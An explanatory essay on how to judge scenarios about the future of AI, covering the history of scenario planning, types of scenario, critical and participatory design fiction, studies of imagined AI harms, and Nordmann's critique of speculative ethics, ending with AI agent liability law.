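# Standards of Evidence for Scenarios About the Future of AI

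## What is an AI scenario, and what is it for?

A scenario describes a possible future and the path to it from the present. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners write scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) because many of the events that worry or attract them have no close precedent, such as machines taking over most office work or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. The writer of a scenario need not think it likely. The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) presents the futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* as tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policy. It says that they are not predictions and that the real future may combine parts of all of them.

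That disclaimer makes scenarios harder to judge than predictions, which fail if the predicted event hasn't happened by its date. Recognising a bad scenario matters because people who warn of catastrophe, people who promise abundance and people who distrust both groups all argue from imagined futures.

The scenario method comes from military planning. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, were trying to reason about nuclear war, which nobody had ever fought. As Fosbrook (2017) recounts in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann of RAND separated "statistical" uncertainty, which mathematics could handle, from "real" uncertainty, which arose from people's differing assumptions and aims and which no formula could remove. Kahn dealt with real uncertainty by writing stories. Each had to show, step by step, how a situation might come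 about and what every actor could do along the way to prevent it, divert it or help it on. According to Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the film term "scenario" because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and started the Hudson Institute, which introduced scenarios to business. In 1969 it began a study of the corporate future sponsored by nearly a hundred corporations, including Coca-Cola and IBM. Shell wrote its first full set of scenarios in 1972, which included an interruption of oil supplies and a jump in prices. The Arab oil embargo soon caused both. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, call this the most legendary of the company's successes. However, two of the three worked for Shell, and Fosbrook questions whether the scenarios improved Shell's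 strategy or profits.

### Scenarios and their neighbours

Planners have complained for decades that nobody agrees what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland tested the complaint by collecting 405 passages that began "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", keeping the 77 that were definitions, and counting how often each word was used. "Future" appeared in 53 of the 77 definitions. They combined the most common terms into one definition: a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future, shaped largely by outside forces, and it belongs to a set whose members differ in some way that matters. Many well-known AI scenarios tell one story with one ending, so they only partly meet this definition.

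An example shows how scenarios differ from other writing about the future. In one possible scenario, an insurer lets AI agents settle small claims in 2027. Complaints stay low, so its rivals do the same, and the regulator asks only that a person sign off large payments. Insurers stop hiring trainees. By 2032 the people signing off have never settled a claim themselves and cannot tell a sound decision from a bad one. This scenario includes no probabilities, but it sets out a chain of causes, and a reader can object to any link in it.

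A forecast is a checkable claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability. For example, a forecaster might say there is a 40 per cent chance that by the end of 2032 American insurers will employ fewer than half as many claims clerks as in 2026. This forecast contains no story, and anyone with the employment figures can score it without knowing the forecaster's reasons.

A thought experiment is an imaginary case used to test a concept or a principle. For example, if a machine could do all of a claims department's work better and at no cost, would the company still owe its clerks anything? The example assumes a free machine in order to set aside the question of money, so it doesn't matter that no real machine is free. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) mentions a video game, *Universal Paperclips*, that takes players through a thought experiment about the "orthogonality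 thesis", the idea that a very high degree of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, including goals that people would find foolish. The game may persuade a player that the idea is coherent, but it is not evidence that anyone will build a highly intelligent machine with a foolish goal.

Fiction has another purpose, which is to entertain. A novel about the last human in a claims department has to hold its readers' interest, and Avin points out that authors earn more by entertaining than by being right about the future. They also prefer robots with bodies to software without them, which makes fiction less useful for thinking about office work, where claims would be settled by a program with no body. Authors do answer to the public and the critics, but these rarely mark a book down for being a poor guide to the future.

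In practice, scenarios can overlap with both fiction and forecasts. Kahn is supposed to have liked the word "scenario" because it suggested story and myth. AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, reads like a thriller but also gives dates that readers can check.

### Three questions a scenario can answer

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a particular target. Börjeson and colleagues extend the word "scenario" to forecasts because so many practitioners do, though they acknowledge that Kahn would have rejected this.

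Predictive work on the claims department would estimate the number of clerks in 2032, either on present trends or on a stated condition, such as a law that requires a human signature on every payment. It needs past data, a model that has worked before and, ideally, a forecaster with a track record. It also needs a reason to believe that whatever produced that data will keep operating, which is usually the weak point. Cornelius and colleagues repeat an observation by Pierre Wack, a founder of scenario planning at Shell, that forecasts do reasonably well while conditions stay similar but go wrong in big shifts, when a company needs them most.

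Explorative scenarios make up most of what governments and international bodies publish about AI. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) examines how advances in AI and trends in the supply of skills could shape employment up to 2030. A scenario of this type needs evidence that each step could happen, but it is not refuted if it doesn't come true. The scenarios in a set also need to differ enough that a plan that works in all of them has been seriously tested. This variety is easy to misjudge. In a pilot exercise on AI emergencies, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) found about as much variation among scenarios within one class of threat as between classes. A planner who picked one typical cyberattack and one typical loss-of-control scenario would have missed about half the variation.

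A normative scenario starts from a target and works backwards. The writer might suppose that by 2035 insurers use AI throughout their operations and every displaced clerk has work at comparable pay, and then ask what would have to happen first. Futures researchers call this backcasting when the target demands deep changes in society; other normative scenarios look for a way to reach the target within existing structures. Trends that point away from the target don't count against the scenario, since they are often the reason for writing it. The writer needs evidence that the proposed measures would work and that somebody has the power and money to carry them out. The writer also has to argue that the target is desirable, which data alone cannot establish.

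### Possible, plausible, probable

All three types rely on judgements about what could happen, and these judgements vary in strength. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, calls a future possible if it might happen, even if it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet; his example is warp drive. A plausible future could happen given what people now understand about physics and society. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because current trends lead there. The classes are nested, so a probable future is also plausible and possible. In the insurance case, someone might reasonably call it probable that software will settle most small claims, plausible that a large insurer will operate without any clerks, and merely possible that one will operate without any people, including directors.

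Someone else might grade all three differently. Voros treats the grades as subjective judgements that people make in the present and revise over time. He notes that the 1969 Moon landing started as "preposterous" and went through most of the grades before it became history.

Scenario writers rely on plausibility more than on any of the other terms, but it is the least exact. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), Wiek, Keeler and colleagues count a scenario as sufficiently plausible when it holds enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable". Calling a possibility plausible therefore means judging that it fits what is known well enough to deserve attention, without assigning it a probability. How much evidence is enough remains open, so when an author calls a scenario plausible, readers still need to know the grounds for that judgment.

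Whether anyone can attach a probability to a scenario depends on how much information is missing. Decision theorists speak of risk when people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. An insurer that has processed millions of claims knows how often a payment goes to the wrong account, and can budget for it. They speak of uncertainty, in a sense that goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, when the probabilities are unknown or too rough to use. The insurer may know that its new software will either please its customers or drive them away, but not how likely either outcome is.

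Often people lack more than the probabilities. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this situation great uncertainty. People may not know what their options are, what could follow from them, which experts to trust, or how much they would value the possible outcomes. Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Its supporters expected it to solve the energy problem and even to revive the frozen dead, while its critics feared mind-controlling implants and machines that copy themselves until they replace humanity. Hansson observed that each camp recognized the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty in its own. He proposed two tests for arguments that rest on a mere possibility, which apply to both hopes and fears.

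Some questions about the future of AI are less uncertain than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked. It argues that the growth of computing power, the sums that investors commit, and the regular way in which models have improved with scale are informative inputs to AI forecasts. A question about next year's computing capacity may therefore be close to a question of risk, but what offices will be like once machines can do all the work in them is still greatly uncertain.

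### Why the evidence is thin

Sarma and colleagues write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI has no precedent, so historical comparisons are of limited use. The typewriter and the spreadsheet changed clerical work, but neither replaced the clerk's judgement. Almost no forecasts about AGI have been settled either, so forecasters have little evidence of how often they are right.

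The speed of AI development makes matters worse. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading laboratories each released a major new model. The International AI Safety Report, which was meant to be annual, needed two interim updates that year. Models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. A careful study of what AI can do in a claims department may therefore describe a system that the department has already replaced.

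Some of the evidence exists but is unavailable to outsiders. AI companies are in the best position to know how much AI is speeding up their own research, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant early sign of a rapid gain in capability. These researchers also expect individual companies to hesitate to share such figures, for fear of competitors and regulators. Outsiders writing about the next two years therefore have to guess at things that some people inside the companies can look up.

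Better access to the laboratories would still not show how people will respond to AI. Hansson stresses that markets, politics and social conventions largely determine how people develop and use a new technology, and that experience is little help in predicting how they will react to one unlike anything before it. Customers may refuse to argue with a machine about a flooded kitchen, for example, or they may prefer it. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, suggests how large the problem is. The median answer for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires employers to adopt the machines, it was 2116. Wording may explain some of that 69-year gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since rephrasing a single question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The two medians were also 13 and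 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey taken the year before. By early 2026 prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to AGI in the 2030s.

### Who writes the future, and for what

Where evidence is this scarce, authors have a lot of room to choose, and researchers now study those choices. Critical scholarship is academic writing that examines technology in terms of power, interests and social harm. It includes science and technology studies, which looks at how societies and their machines shape each other; critical data studies, which takes a similar approach to the collection and use of data; and critical design, whose practitioners invent products to provoke debate. Research on the future has a critical strand too. Börjeson and colleagues describe it as a perspective, inspired by the philosopher Michel Foucault, that analyses historical context and power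 relations and emphasises how difficult it is to say anything about the future at all.

*Four Futures for Jobs* brings together the views of corporate strategy chiefs and other experts from the World Economic Forum's networks. A critical scholar would ask whether any clerks had a say, which is a fair question. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review of 59 papers, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) quote Cynthia Selin, who studies scenario planning, as saying that scenarios are "always selective and political". But showing whose interests a scenario serves does not show that the events in it could not happen. Critical scholars also write scenarios, often dark ones, which are selective too.

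Wiek and colleagues suggest that the criteria for good knowledge about the future can depend on what the knowledge is for. This is hard to apply when a single text has several purposes. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind *The future of AI*, chose its five scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought and to help policymakers test their plans. An extreme scenario may provoke thought, but a ministry about to spend money because of it would want some reason to believe it could occur. The ministry would not need to think it likely, since *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that under deep uncertainty planners cannot just follow the likeliest forecast and have to prepare for the whole range. A journal editor deciding whether to publish the same scenario as research, or a reader deciding whether to believe it, may need a different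 standard of evidence.

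## How do critical scholars use imagined AI futures?

Critical scholars seldom write about the future to forecast it. Some build products that are not for sale or publish short stories in academic journals, and others pay newspaper readers to imagine what could go wrong with the news. This work shouldn't be judged as forecasting. But people later cite some of it to support claims about what AI will do, and those claims need their own evidence.

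### Fake products, stories and paid writers

Speculative design means making objects, images or proposals from an imagined world so that people will discuss the real one. It is usually credited to the designers Tony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who began in the late 1990s under the name "critical design", in contrast to "affirmative" design, which supports the way things are. *Speculative Design in HCI* (Wong and Khovanskaya 2018) describes an example from 2014. Visitors to CHI, an annual conference on how people interact with computers, found signs in the restrooms for a project called Quantified Toilets. According to the signs, data from the toilets could reveal a person's sex, blood alcohol, drug use and other medical details. A website streamed the results. The project's designers had simulated all the data to start an argument about surveillance and consent, and for that purpose it didn't matter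 whether the project depicted future toilets accurately.

Design fiction adds a plot. In one of eight design fictions about universities that Andrew Cox published in 2020, a student finds an app that monitors everything a bit intrusive, but also helpful, and feels safer because of it. Social science fiction is a looser name for stories that explore social questions, often written by researchers. The terms overlap so much that the choice between them matters little.

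*Predictions Volume 1* (Hogan, Laser and Ongweso, 2026) contains fifteen short texts, mostly by scholars of science, technology and media. In Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal's "Small", a predictive system measures everything people do against a schedule, and the main character's score is falling. Jacqueline Jenkins's "Tourism" is written as a talk given in 2124 about resorts that sell people the emotions they have lost.

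In participatory scenario writing, researchers ask other people to write the scenarios, often people with no training in the technology. Its supporters argue that experts tend to predict what they hope for, while ordinary users know more about how a technology would fit into daily life.

### What a dystopia can do

A story set in 2040 might show people with flooded kitchens pleading with an insurer's software, which pays only those who sound distressed enough. If insurers already treat a claimant's tone of voice as evidence of honesty, the story exaggerates that assumption enough for readers to notice it, and it can do so even if 2040 turns out differently. Many people who would skip a report on voice analysis might read the story.

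Hogan and colleagues argue more broadly that predictions reveal the beliefs and biases of the people who make them, and that technology companies use promises about the future as advertising. Readers of a rival story may see that the future a company promises is only one of several that people could build. The editors quote the novelist Cory Doctorow, who compares prediction to a route map for a railway and asks whether it would be better to steer. They hope readers will treasure the texts as an "archive of feeling". A record of what scholars feared in 2025 has some value even if those fears turn out to be wrong.

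Critical scholars also use imagined futures to include people whom technology companies rarely consult. Harrington and Dillahunt, who worked with young Black adults, complain that popular design fictions centre on the needs of affluent white people in rich countries. Other researchers walked with ovaHimba people through their communities in Namibia and Angola while the group discussed what technology it wanted. A team in Morocco used storyboards so that people who could not read could take part. A questionnaire about AI policy would have reached few of these people and would have fixed the topics in advance.

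The third benefit is reflection. Computer science teachers have used the television series *Black Mirror* to get students thinking about the ethics of what they might build. In another project, a practitioner who had tried many AI ethics tools said that clients hated how abstract the tools were and would love a process built around specific situations.

The method does not guarantee these benefits. Wong and Khovanskaya trace a second history of speculative design, in which a research group at Xerox's PARC laboratory in California introduced it to the field. They argue that critical designers were accepted partly because their work resembled things companies already made, such as concept videos and planning scenarios. Designers can therefore use the same mock-up to promote a product or to criticize it. The work is critical because of its author's agenda, which does not make its picture of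 the future any more reliable.

### What researchers use scenarios for, and how they judge them

Barnett and colleagues' review of computing research gives the best available count of these uses. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 and screened 555 records. They rejected 436 on the abstract, most often because the paper did not build scenarios about the future. Many of those papers used "scenario" to mean a test situation, such as one that a self-driving car might meet. The reviewers read the other 119 papers in full and kept 59. The number of papers using the method rose from an average of two a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers, all but one of them from 2022 or later.

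The reviewers assigned each paper one main objective:

| Main objective | Papers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the needs and values of people affected | 22 | 37% | What older adults expect of a voice assistant that gives health information |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 | 20% | Audio stories for blind and low-vision people |
| Provoke ethical reflection and critical awareness | 10 | 17% | Stories about technology for communicating with pets |
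| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 | 17% | Malicious manipulation of perception in virtual reality |
| Explore perceptions and impact of new technologies | 5 | 8% | A stick for sharing smells as people share photos |

Only ten papers set out mainly to anticipate harm. Their subjects followed the technology news: connected household devices in 2019, privacy in 2020, virtual and augmented reality in 2022 and 2023, and AI in 2024. Perhaps the researchers were sensibly responding to whatever was about to reach the public. Still, researchers who use this method tend to study subjects that already have wide attention, which is a mild concern for people who want early warning.

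In three of the papers, the researchers alone wrote and judged the scenarios. The other 56 involved other people, and Barnett and colleagues graded these papers by how much power the participants had. In 21 papers, the researchers only consulted participants, for example by asking them to rank options or give feedback. In 13, participants could change what the researchers had drafted, and in 17 they helped create the scenarios but did not have equal authority. They had real control over the outcome in only five. The reviewers found no clear link between a paper's objective and its level of participation.

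Evaluating a scenario often meant something other than testing it. In the papers that only consulted people, the aim was to learn how those people saw a technology and its effects. In 12 of the 17 papers where participants helped to create the scenarios, the creators were also the evaluators. Barnett and colleagues recorded the number and expertise of each paper's evaluators, but they give no count of papers that checked whether the imagined events could happen. Their review therefore doesn't show whether such checks are common. It also leaves out journals in social science, philosophy and law, where much of the more literary work appears.

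### Do the stories contain anything new?

If imagined futures help people think beyond the present, they should contain some ideas that the ordinary literature lacks. *Imagining the future of artificial intelligence in education* (2024) looked for such ideas in 100 pieces of social science fiction written by researchers. Its two authors collected the stories from journals and edited books. One author coded the stories and grouped them into themes, and the other reviewed the result.

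The stories fall into four themes. In the stories about education design, AI marks essays, tailors lessons to each pupil and decides what knowledge people can access, while students hand over their assignments to it and lose motivation. The ethical theme covers bias and surveillance, including systems that track eye movements to catch cheats and, at the extreme, compulsory microchips. In the stories about social impact, students trust AI over their teachers or grow attached to an artificial friend, though in some AI also brings classmates together. The sustainability theme is almost entirely bleak, with servers consuming huge amounts of energy.

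Most of the stories are set in the near future, and most are dark. The two researchers call the results "fairly conservative" and conclude that most of the writers stayed within existing arguments about AI in education. The stories instead added detail, such as what it might be like to sit in a monitored classroom. The researchers suggest that this pattern reflects who writes such fiction, mainly critical scholars of education. They acknowledge that other readers might have found different themes.

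This finding barely weakens the stories as criticism, since a satire of classroom surveillance can make readers see a familiar worry afresh. But it does limit what the stories can show about the future. Their authors had probably read much of the same research, so treating a hundred stories that mention surveillance as a hundred separate warnings would mean counting that research repeatedly.

Asking a wider range of people might help. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used an online panel to recruit 52 news consumers, 52 content creators and 52 technology developers living in the European Union. Each was paid to write a story of around 300 words, set five years in the future, about risks or negative impacts of generative AI in the news. The researchers asked for creative, specific, believable and plausible stories, and promised a £2 bonus for the best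 tenth. They removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that showed signs of having been written by a chatbot, which left 119 stories from 35 consumers, 41 creators and 43 developers.

The researchers sorted the harms into ten themes. Declining media quality, such as inaccurate or sensational reporting, appeared in nearly every story. Job losses, misinformation and social division were also common, while hacking and the loss of human autonomy were rare. Only the news consumers raised harm to mental health, and only the developers raised loss of control over AI. A company that consulted only its developers might therefore have missed a harm that mattered to its readers. This counts in the method's favour, although the groups were small.

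The study cannot show how the harms of AI compare with its benefits, because the instructions asked only for harms. Before writing, participants also read about the limitations of generative AI, including problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and all three appeared in the stories. Some participants would surely have thought of them anyway, but nobody can tell how many. The sample was also less varied than its three groups suggest, since 106 of the 119 writers were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. The same researchers avoided the first problem in *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) by letting 106 people in the United States choose between desirable and undesirable effects.

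### Critique or prediction

A dystopia can be a critique, a prediction, or both, and different evidence counts against each use. As a critique, the story of the distressed claimants is about insurers now, and it fails if they do nothing of the kind and have no wish to. The prediction fails if insurers pay claims in some other way in 2040, though critics can challenge it sooner by showing that a step on the way is unlikely. If software turns out to be hopeless at judging distress, the prediction becomes less likely, since insurers might give up on the idea. The critique could still become stronger, because an insurer that used such software would be refusing people at random.

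A critique that uses an imagined future needs accurate facts about the present, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that future is. An author who mocks a practice should be able to show that somebody follows it, or at least sells it. Readers can reasonably object to a dystopia that exaggerates present practices beyond recognition, even if its author never claimed to predict anything.

The other uses need different kinds of evidence. When researchers use stories to learn about people's needs and values, the stories are evidence about the people who wrote them. If the sample is suitable and the instructions do not suggest the answer, the stories can show, for example, that journalists fear for their jobs, but not that the jobs will disappear. Researchers who work with marginalised groups have to show who decided what the story would contain. Such a story is open to objection if the researchers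 chose its subject and ending, but not because the technology in it may never exist.

Researchers can test a claim to provoke reflection by checking whether people think differently afterwards. In one of the papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, participants used model cards, short documents that describe a trained AI model and its performance. The cards prompted them to consider the ethics of their decisions, but they wrote down only the decisions they considered ethical. A researcher who had asked whether they found the exercise thought-provoking would probably have missed this.

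The exemption for imagined futures that aren't meant as predictions doesn't cover those used to anticipate threats. A paper that warns of malicious uses of AI claims that certain events could happen, so it needs evidence for each step, like any other explorative scenario. Saying that the story was only meant to make people think doesn't answer a doubt about feasibility. Readers who accept this answer make the mistake that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised, of starting from a mere possibility and continuing as if it were certain.

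*Predictions Volume 1* shows how easily the uses mix. Its editors define predictions as claims that are meant to come true, but also say they want to subvert the idea of predictability. Alongside the resorts that sell emotions, the volume includes Nicole Starosielski's "Cables", which predicts that the internet will go on depending on physical infrastructure and that a changing environment will make its undersea cables more vulnerable. The editors call this a "hard prediction" and find it likely. They may well be right, but a reader would want figures on cable faults and seabed conditions before believing it, and would not ask for such evidence about the resorts. The editors also recognize a related danger, that criticism of hype can feed the hype, which Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype".

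### How a hacked radio station became a policy finding

In 2023 a participant in *Anticipating Impacts* imagined a radio station hacked by a criminal group with links to former journalists and presenters. Kieslich and colleagues quoted the passage to illustrate their security theme, which they said seldom came up. They still included security in their list of ten themes, which does not show how often each theme occurred.

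The next year, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used the list in *Simulating Policy Impacts*. By then it had 50 specific types of impact. They called it an "already established taxonomy" and cited the work behind it among research "identifying AI harms". They had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write three stories for each type, set in the United States in 2029. The model then rewrote each story as if the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act had become law. The researchers discarded 11 types because the stories did not represent them well enough, and 234 people rated the rest for severity, plausibility, scale and effect on vulnerable groups. The raters thought the rules would help with harms to labour and well-being but do little about social cohesion and security.

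A policymaker who reads that summary learns that people expect transparency rules to do little for security. The security category comes from a few short stories by people whom researchers had paid to imagine harms. Rare ideas also received more emphasis than they had in the original stories, because GPT-4 wrote as many stories for each rare type of harm as for each common one.

Barnett and colleagues openly explain that the list came from stories, write of "perceived" effects, and recommend their method as a first step before experiments or pilot schemes. The risk is also real, since hackers do attack news organisations. The problem is the word "established", which suggests that someone had checked whether the harms occur, when the original study had only recorded that people imagined them. The researchers also argue that building on the list deals with the problems of plausibility and bias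 that come with more speculative uses of language models. The list did give GPT-4 a wider range of topics, since the model kept repeating a few topics without it, but it could not make any of the topics more plausible. Raters found most of the stories plausible, but this shows that GPT-4 can write a believable story about a harm, not how likely the harm is.

The work has since moved closer to policy advice. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) used scenarios to develop proposals about who should do what to reduce each harm. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used a model to rewrite stories as if particular measures were law, such as a duty on news publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-generated articles. The instructions for the original stories required harms and prohibited any attempt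 to resolve them. Exercises like these can help find remedies that people consider sensible. A ministry would still need other evidence, from incident records or trials, to know how common the harm is and whether the remedy works.

Authors could prevent much of this drift by stating in a few sentences what a story is for, who paid for it and what the writers had to include. *Science fiction for hire?* (Marshall, Jennings and Anderton, 2023) describes a growing market for commissioned fiction about the future, with the French defence innovation agency among the clients, and warns that sponsors' money may put pressure on writers to convince readers of a particular view.

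Authors could also mark which parts of a story are based on research. The novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015), about a future war with China, does this with footnotes that tie its main extrapolations to work on real technologies. But footnotes can also mislead, since a well-documented weapon doesn't make the war in the story any more likely. It would help if authors also footnoted the characters' decisions, or admitted that they invented them.

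A short note beside the list of harms would have been enough for the hacked radio station. It could have stated that the researchers asked only for harms and that few participants mentioned security, and referred readers seeking evidence of hacking to records of actual attacks.

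## What goes wrong when a possible future is treated as a coming one?

In the mid-2000s, philosophers were debating whether everyone would have a right to technologies that enhance the mind, whether machines that read thoughts would invade privacy, and whether people had a duty to pursue immortality. None of these technologies existed, though many people expected nanotechnology to deliver them. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, called such debates speculative ethics, meaning ethical debate about technologies that may never exist. He thought supporters and opponents were making the same mistake of accepting a future that neither had good reason to expect. Critics of AI scenarios now make the same complaint, often in nearly the same words, though only part of it is still right.

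### How the "if" disappears

An if-and-then argument starts with something a technology might one day do and ends with something people must do now. Along the way, the speaker begins to treat the possibility as something that is coming. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, analyses one of Nordmann's examples. In it, the speaker argues that if engineers achieve molecular manufacturing, the building of goods molecule by molecule, within 20 to 50 years (X), the world will enter an age of abundance (Y), and so people need to reorganise their economies (A). The speaker goes straight on to A without supporting the two claims it depends on, that X is feasible in that time and that X would cause Y. The discussion of A may be excellent, and may even persuade readers that X is coming, because few people expect serious scholars to plan at length for something that isn't.

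Nordmann's clearest example concerns immortality. He accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The shortened version drops the condition and treats anyone who questions whether research can bring about immortality within a relevant period as complicit in murder. The accusation has moved from people who withhold a working treatment to people who doubt that anyone will find one. This makes a doubt about biology hard to raise, because it is now treated as a moral offence.

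Nordmann's example helps explain the fallacy, but he does not show that anybody argued in quite this way. He quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, as seeing no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. That is a claim about what a cure would be worth, and de Grey could hold it while admitting that the cure may never come.

One documented case comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The minutes reported that patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. They said that at a similar rate of progress the devices might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that this projection treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a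 computer chip, as if it governed all technology.

The arithmetic is also weak, because two data points fit both linear and exponential growth. Ordinary speech runs at about 750 letters a minute. If the devices' bit rate had risen by the same amount every year, they would have reached about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If their speed had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, they would have passed natural speech around 2013. Neither projection matches the date in the minutes.

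Some alarming conditionals are sound. Nordmann contrasts his examples with the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. He says that instead of working out an ethics for life under the sea, people who heard this asked whether the trends were likely to continue and whether anyone could stop them. Both questions are about the past and the present, so people can investigate them.

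Readers of AI scenarios can check the evidence for a prediction before accepting what is said to follow from it. Someone who is told that insurers will have no human staff by 2035, and that governments must therefore redesign the welfare state, can ask what share of insurance claims software settles today, how often it makes mistakes, and whether regulators are moving towards letting it sign off the rest. The answers may not show whether the prediction is right, but they will show how much evidence supports it.

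Nordmann also wants people to distinguish what is physically possible, which no law of nature rules out, from what is technically possible, which human beings can build. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) illustrates the difference with brain implants. Ethicists were worrying about the privacy of thoughts that an implant would read from the brain, and sensors were improving fast. But the brain adapts to an implant, and other regions may take over the functions of the region where it sits, so nobody could predict how brain and implant would work together. Reading thoughts would also require rapid progress in linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology. The ethicists had assumed that these fields would keep up with sensors, although they tend to move much more slowly.

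### What survives of the three charges

Nordmann accuses speculative ethics of sleight of hand, of wasting ethical concern, which is scarce, and of asking questions that are unintelligible.

The charge of sleight of hand still holds because it concerns a step in reasoning, whoever takes it and whether or not the technology ever arrives. An executive who says that AI might end scarcity, so governments must start planning how to share the proceeds, makes the same mistake as a campaigner who says that AI might escape control, so governments must start planning for its rule. Both treat a possible future as a coming one without giving a reason to expect it, though either could turn out to be right.

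The complaint about unintelligible questions is harder to apply outside its original subject, human enhancement. Nordmann argues that people cannot judge an improved humanity because they cannot imagine being other than they are. He asks whether the world would be better with more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, or whether a crowd of them would start beating one another up. Because people cannot answer such questions, he argues, they treat a person as a machine with adjustable settings and ask for a longer life or a faster memory. This may be a fair objection to some plans for improving people, but it has little force against most AI scenarios. A clerk can understand what it would mean to lose her job to software, and extinction is not a difficult idea to grasp. The philosopher Rebecca Roache, who answered Nordmann in 2008, doubted that the problem existed at all.

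The most disputed objection is that remote scenarios waste ethicists' time. The editors of a book on nanoethics had written that even remote scenarios deserve consideration if they are disruptive enough, and suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores opportunity costs, because ethicists who work on one question are not working on another. Ethicists discussed reading thoughts but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which can greatly help patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter moods and even personalities. They also paid little attention to remote patient monitoring, although it was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals.

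Roache thought that ethicists should concentrate on whatever matters most, which need not be current or likely, and that the argument about speculation was a distraction. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the outcome is bad enough. Suppose an insurer faces an even chance of losing £2 million to fraud and a one in a hundred chance of a software failure that would cost £500 million. The expected loss is £1 million from fraud and £5 million from the software failure, so if both are equally easy to reduce, the board should spend more of its time on the software failure, even though it probably won't happen. Roache also warned that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

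Her reply refutes the idea that people may ignore a danger just because it is unlikely. However, the insurer's calculation depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure. Disputes about technologies without precedent often have no such figure, and if writers can choose their own, they can justify almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. Hansson designed his two tests for this situation.

The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts speculation, which he calls explorative philosophy, on two conditions. Authors must make clear what kind of knowledge their picture of the future rests on, and they must not present the result as applied ethics. A philosopher may imagine a claims department with no people in it to find out what people value about human judgement, but she cannot then tell a regulator what to do about such a department. Nordmann would probably not object, since he accepts thought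 experiments about evil demons and brains in vats as long as philosophers learn from them without believing them.

Urueña argues that Nordmann considers only the kind of anticipation that tries to know what will happen, and that there are at least three others: planning around a target, exploring several futures, and studying who is promoting a vision and what it assumes. A group that compares several incompatible futures is less likely to mistake one of them for the future. Nordmann himself recommends the critical study of visions, so by Urueña's definition he already favours anticipation.

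Urueña concedes that every scenario exercise takes some assumptions as given, and treating some possibilities as facts seems inevitable to him. People can do this with well-supported futures as well as wild ones, and he suggests they may have done it too little with climate change. His defence works for researchers who build several scenarios and keep them all in mind, but it works less well for readers who come across those scenarios later, because a journalist with room for only one will probably pick the most dramatic.

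### Machine agency, nineteen years on

Readers can test Nordmann's judgement against his own list of if-and-thens. One of them, which he traced to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others, was roughly that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, societies need to change their criminal codes to hold machines responsible.

AI systems have become agents, at least in the everyday sense, but legal personhood has not followed. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that book travel, move money and negotiate terms with less and less human supervision. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts that courts will not treat AI agents as legal persons, since an agent cannot pay a fine or appear in court. It predicts that judges will instead turn to familiar law on products, contracts and people who act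 on behalf of others.

California has gone in the opposite direction from Pearson. Its *AB 316* stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker Botts, some developers had already tried that defence. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

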